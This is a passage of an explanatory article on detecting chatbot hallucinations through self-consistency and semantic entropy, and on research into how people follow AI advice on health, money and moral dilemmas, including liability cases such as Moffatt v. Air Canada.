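4. Give the original a score between 0, if the others agree with it, and 1, if they disagree.

Suppose a model says the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born in 1955. When asked ten more times, it answers 1955 four times, 1960 three times, 1957 twice and 1962 once. Six of the ten new answers differ from the original, so the score is 0.6.

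A related measure, semantic entropy, describes how widely the answers are spread, without singling one out. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method that uses it to detect false answers. The method first groups answers that mean the same thing, so "He was born in 1955" and "His birth year is 1955" count as the same answer. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all groups. For Freeman's birth year, this is 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.85 bits.

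| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten agree | 0 bits |
| Nine agree, one differs | 0.47 bits |
| Groups of four, three, two and one | 1.85 bits |
| All ten differ | 3.32 bits |

Grouping answers by meaning matters because a model can word one answer in ten ways. If the software compared only the wording, it would measure 3.32 bits of entropy, the same as for ten different birth years.

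A high score warns that the model may be guessing, but it doesn't identify the right answer. Only two of the ten imagined answers gave Freeman's actual birth year, 1957. The score can also be high when nothing is wrong, for example when someone asks for the name of any French river.

Long explanations need to be checked fact by fact, because one sentence can combine a correct birthplace with an invented date. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) compares individual facts rather than whole sentences across answers, and reports that this makes errors considerably easier to correct.

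### Contradictions that never reach the reader

Mündler and colleagues needed only two versions of each sentence because they controlled what the second one was about. When ChatGPT wrote that Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, their software reduced the claim to "He; was born; ___" and had ChatGPT fill in the blank. This time it wrote 1960. The software then used a second query to check whether the two sentences contradicted each other and a third to remove the disputed detail, leaving only that Freeman was born in the United States.

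They applied this to encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects. At least one second version contradicted the first for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, 15.7% of GPT-4's, and 22.9% of those from Vicuna-13B, the weakest of the four models. The second versions were not part of the original answers, so these percentages do not measure how often sentences within an answer conflicted with each other.

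The researchers could not verify or refute 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions, or about 6% of all its sentences, using Wikipedia or text from a web search. A careful reader with a search engine would probably have found nothing either way on these claims, but when two versions contradict each other, at least one must be false. Consistency checks can therefore catch some inventions that looking for a source would miss. In a separate test on short questions, giving ChatGPT relevant text beforehand only reduced the share of its answers with a detected contradiction from 18.2% to 12.7%.

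When ChatGPT checked its own text, 84.2% of the contradictions it reported were real, and it found 83.2% of those that human annotators had identified. The revision step removed 89.5% of the contradictions without reducing the amount of information in the text. But the check used 79 times as many tokens as writing the description and cost about 4 cents, which was affordable for one important answer but not for every chatbot reply. Oliveira and colleagues suggest using detectors for inconsistencies and invented references alongside human evaluators, who tend to be swayed by length, formality and the number of citations.

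### Why a repeated error escapes

Every version of an answer comes from the same model, so they can all contain the same error. If the model gives one particular wrong answer with a probability of 95%, ten samples will all repeat it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the semantic entropy will be 0. In most of the remaining cases, one or two samples will differ, but the majority will still give the wrong answer. A check with only two samples will find a disagreement at most about 10% of the time, compared with 70% for the spread-out answers about Freeman's birth year.

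A model can consistently repeat a false claim for several reasons. Its training text may repeat a popular misconception more often than the correction. It may apply the same faulty method each time, as DeepSeek-R1 seems to have done when it rarely disagreed with itself but got 39% of its examples wrong. The question may also contain the error. If a user asks why a wrong answer is right, every sample may defend that answer. Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address incorrect content that a model produces consistently.

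Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that a model's internal activity could help with common misconceptions. On these, it was usually a better guide to the right answer than the model's output. Only someone with access to the model's internals can use this signal. Other readers can ask a different model, which helps when the two have learned different mistakes. If both learned the same misconception from the same websites, their answers will match, and the reader will need a source that does not repeat the misconception.

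## What follows for chatbots that advise people on decisions

People ask chatbots for help with decisions as well as facts. In a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider. A survey by the price-comparison company Uswitch, *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), found that 43% of UK adults had asked a chatbot for personal advice and 18% had acted on such advice without a second opinion.

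### Why advice is hard to check

When a person has to decide whether to follow a chatbot's advice, the explanation may be the only evidence of whether the advice is good. A borrower can look up which of two animals has denser fur, but not which of two loans is better, because that depends on the borrower's income, plans and tolerance for risk. The outcome may take years to appear, and the borrower never sees how the other loan would have turned out. Even then, the outcome is weak evidence, since poor advice sometimes works out well and sound advice sometimes works out badly.

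Suppose a borrower needs $10,000 and has two offers. A chatbot recommends the six-year loan, explaining that its lower rate and lower payments make it cheaper overall. It gives these figures:

| | Three-year loan | Six-year loan |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 9% | 7% |
| Monthly payment | $318 | $170 |
| Number of payments | 36 | 72 |

The three-year loan costs 36 × $318, or $11,448, and the six-year loan costs 72 × $170, or $12,240. By the chatbot's own figures, the loan it calls cheaper costs $792 more. The six-year loan does have a lower rate and lower payments, which makes the conclusion sound right, and a reader has to multiply twice to find the error.

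If the chatbot had misread the second offer as 4% with payments of $156, the total would have been $11,232 and the recommendation would have followed from the figures. The borrower could catch that mistake only by checking the lender's offer. The chatbot could also have recommended the six-year loan because smaller payments are safer for someone who might lose their job. The borrower can't look up in any document whether that justifies paying $792 more, but they can judge whether it applies to them.

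Explanations are therefore especially useful in advice, because people can agree with a recommendation and reject the reasons for it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, give the example of a parent choosing between a promotion and more time with the children. An adviser could recommend family time because being present matters, or because saying no now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. The researchers measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. In 40% of choices, participants preferred to ask the adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favor. They chose the adviser that matched both their values and the expected decision about 8 percentage points less often.

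The researchers inferred the expected decision from a questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" recommendation. But if people choose an adviser partly by its reasons, a model that can use a person's own values to argue for either option may win their trust whichever option it recommends. Participants were more careful about giving an adviser control. When they considered new tasks, they chose to have no adviser in 12% of choices if they would only consult it, and in 38% if it would act for them.

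### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

People also have to decide whether they know enough to act. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this decision with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to answers from the model Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong on these questions.

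One of the experiments, with 843 people, also varied whether participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The last column is what the other two leave:

| Condition | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 41% | 32% |
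| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 8% | 76% |

With AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know", and they got fewer answers right than people without it. Some must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed. With money at stake, these averages work out to a loss of about 3 cents over six questions without AI and 36 cents with it, compared with no loss for someone who answered "I don't know" every time.

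In the three experiments that tested the effect of money, participants with no money at stake got 27.5% of answers right without AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. These effects did not require detailed explanations, since the model was instructed to answer briefly. They also appeared when the software displayed the model's answer automatically, as many search engines now do.

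The loss of accuracy can't be generalized directly to ordinary advice, because the researchers chose details that are largely absent from text on the web so that the model would fail. In the researchers' tests, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got the questions right, except for the hardest one. People would be more accurate if they took the answers of a model that is usually right, even if they never checked them. The study doesn't show whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the model is usually right.

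The change in willingness to answer is more relevant to decisions, where the equivalent of "I don't know" is to wait or ask a professional. Money made participants somewhat more cautious. In the experiment shown in the table, they consulted the model on an average of 4.53 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.27 when it wasn't. A person with chest pain has far more at stake than 10 cents and may be more careful than these participants were.

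### Opposite advice, equally persuasive

A chatbot can also give different users opposite advice on the same question. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, but no single user would see the contradiction.

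They then showed each participant one of these answers before asking about a runaway trolley. In one version, participants judged whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley from killing five people. The advice changed the majority's judgment, whether participants knew it came from ChatGPT or thought it came from a "moral advisor". Most people didn't notice its effect, since 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice afterward, so the result describes people who had paid attention.

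To find out whether ChatGPT's arguments caused this effect, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, removed them for half of the participants. The table shows how many of the 1,269 people in the analysis then judged it right to push the stranger:

| Adviser named | Advised to push, with reasons | Advised to push, no reasons | Advised not to, with reasons | Advised not to, no reasons |
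|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 77% | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | 75% | 78% | 18% | 19% |

Adding reasons to ChatGPT's advice made no significant difference to people's judgments. Among those who followed the advice, people who saw reasons rated it more plausible than people who didn't (4.31 versus 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 6). Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma and justify their judgment afterward. If so, better explanations would do little to protect them, because they would have followed the advice without an explanation.

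Trolley problems are an extreme case because they have no agreed answer and participants had nothing at stake. ChatGPT had also stopped taking sides on them by the time of the second paper. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people did respond to reasons, perhaps because they saw three advisers side by side. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) tested other kinds of decisions in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice affected some non-moral decisions, and its influence was similar to that of expert advice. But the advice had no effect when ChatGPT recommended taking a low reward immediately.

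### Good models, poor decisions

Many health questions have right answers, so researchers can measure whether a chatbot leads people to them. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomized trial led by Andrew Bean and published in *Nature Medicine*. Nearly 1,300 people read scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man developing a severe headache after a night out. They had to identify the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to a hospital. One group used a language model, and the other used methods such as web searches or their own judgment.

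The models did well in standard tests without human users, but people who used them did not make better decisions than the other group. Bean and colleagues identified three problems. People often didn't know what information to give the model, small differences in wording led to very different answers, and the replies mixed good and bad recommendations that users struggled to tell apart. Only the third involves spotting a bad explanation. With the first, someone who doesn't mention a stiff neck may get advice that is reasonable for the symptoms they described but wrong for them.

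Medical training seems to help people use a chatbot's advice. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial with 68 students. Those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. But the model must usually have had the right answer, so the trial gives little evidence of how well students would reject a wrong one.

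Chatbots also still give wrong advice. *CARE-Bench* cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. These rates may not apply to ordinary conversations, because *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) examines how a multiple-choice format contributes to such apparent failures.

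A separate audit tested five chatbots in February 2025 on health topics prone to misinformation, including vaccines, cancer and nutrition. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026), experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic. The models are now dated, and the questions were harder than usual.

### Should a chatbot advise only with sources or a professional?

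One response to these risks is to let chatbots advise only when the user can check the advice or a professional will review it. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that uses 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association to guide people. Each recommendation follows a published procedure, so someone can check where it came from. The system navigated the flowcharts correctly 99.10% of the time, but this was in simulated conversations. Bean's participants often didn't know what to tell a chatbot, and a flowchart helps with this only if the person understands its questions and answers them accurately.

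A user who opens every research link a chatbot provides can confirm that the studies exist but may not learn that other studies reached a different conclusion. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) found that the evidence chatbots retrieve on medical questions is incomplete and biased toward larger trials. It cites an earlier test in which ChatGPT found one of 24 relevant randomized trials and Bing AI found two.

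Review by a professional who knows the field avoids this problem. The chatbot can also prepare the person for an appointment and leave the decision to them and their doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health App. People who used a chatbot designed for this purpose more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask than people who used a minimally prompted one. Clinicians rated the specially designed chatbot's conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe. The trial compared chatbots with each other and surveyed participants before their appointments, so it doesn't show whether the appointments went better.

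The main objection to requiring professional review is that it is often unavailable when people want advice. *CARE-Bench* cites an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot, in which people asked more questions about personal symptoms and emotional health in the evening and at night. If a professional had to review every answer, many of these people would have only a search engine to consult.

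### Should it show its doubts?

Another approach is to change how a chatbot presents its advice. Krügel and colleagues (2023) suggest that chatbots should refuse to take a moral stance, or ideally give arguments on both sides with a caveat. But they caution that a chatbot may not recognize everyday dilemmas, because these are subtle. Two-sided explanations can also make people reject good advice, and are most useful when a model is often wrong.

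A chatbot could state what its recommendation depends on. In the loan example, it could give the total cost of each loan and say that the six-year one makes sense only if the borrower can't safely afford $318 a month. This would give the borrower something specific to check. It would also reveal the mistake in the original explanation, because the two totals, $11,448 and $12,240, would appear side by side.

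Warnings and buttons for checking answers are easier to add, but they depend on people using them. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try what they thought was a new health assistant. It gave them false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was and whether people saw a small warning icon, a verification button they had to click, a verification button they could ignore, or none of these.

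According to Liao and Sundar, people trusted the conversational version more because they were less likely to think of it as a mechanical system that can't make subjective judgments. McVerry reports that nearly half of the participants checked the information when they had the option. Trust fell only among those who clicked, so the warning icon alone didn't lower it. People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful. Even so, developers who want to reduce misplaced trust should have more success with a check that people actually perform than with another disclaimer, provided the check draws on reliable evidence.

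### Compared with what?

Defenders of imperfect chatbot advice argue that it should be compared with what people would otherwise do, since friends, websites and professionals also make mistakes. In the Uswitch survey, 23% of AI users said wrong chatbot advice had caused them a real problem, but we can't tell from this how many would say the same about advice from relatives.

Based on the triage figures, if 100 people with a clear emergency all followed ChatGPT Health's advice, about 48 would seek care urgently enough. This would be an improvement only if fewer than 48 would have done so on their own. At that error rate, the chatbot would probably do harm for symptoms that most people recognize as an emergency. It could still help with a condition that few people would take seriously without advice.

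The best evidence on everyday advice comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Most of the 2,302 UK participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received some suggestions. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice.

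The advice was rarely dangerous. The researchers filtered out messages that an automated grader flagged as harmful, then reviewed them by hand. They found that 0.09% of all messages were potentially harmful and that, without the filter, 22 people would have seen at least one. But harmless advice can still be a poor choice for the person who asked. The advice in the trial also brought no lasting gain in well-being over a conversation about hobbies, so the trial is better evidence that such advice is mostly safe than that people need it.

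Purpose-built systems may do more good. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that students assigned to use a well-being app called Flourish improved in positive mood and sense of belonging compared with a control group, though the app offered support more than advice on decisions. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues found in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* that people learned about as much from a chatbot as from searching the web. Together with Bean's trial, this suggests that chatbots are more reliably useful for learning about a subject than for deciding what to do about a symptom.

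Much of the evidence on health chatbots is indirect. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, notes that research on symptom checking mostly measures what people say they intend to do. Some experiments found that people intended to follow a doctor's advice more closely than a chatbot's. This would reduce both the harm from bad chatbot advice and the benefit from good advice.

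### Who answers for wrong advice

Courts have begun to decide who pays when a chatbot is wrong. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It replied that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets for $1,630.36, applied within the 90 days and didn't get the discount.

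In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

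The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The Civil Resolution Tribunal said customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another, and found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot even though the correct rule was one click away.

The decision is a limited guide to other cases. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish that it was a language model. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* comments that small-claims courts probably won't set the rules on AI and corporate liability. The chatbot's error and the size of Moffatt's loss were also easy to prove from Air Canada's written policy and the fares. Someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice would have trouble proving either.

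A German court has since taken a similar view of search summaries. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), a post on a technology consultancy's website, reports that on June 9, 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews. The overviews had linked two publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, but the court rejected this defense. The ruling protects people whom an AI system falsely describes, which is different from compensating someone who followed its advice.

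Lawsuits against OpenAI now raise that second question. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that dangerous and inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lungs). CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT violated California law by advising a man on mental health treatment. In both suits, the users had asked a general-purpose chatbot, whereas Moffatt had asked a company about its own policy.

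Uswitch reports that the UK government is bringing chatbots under the Online Safety Act and that new EU rules require chatbots to remind users that they are machines. These reminders may keep people from mistaking a chatbot for a person, but they are unlikely to make bad advice much less persuasive. In Krügel and colleagues' first experiment, people who knew the advice came from ChatGPT followed it almost as often as those who thought it came from a moral advisor.
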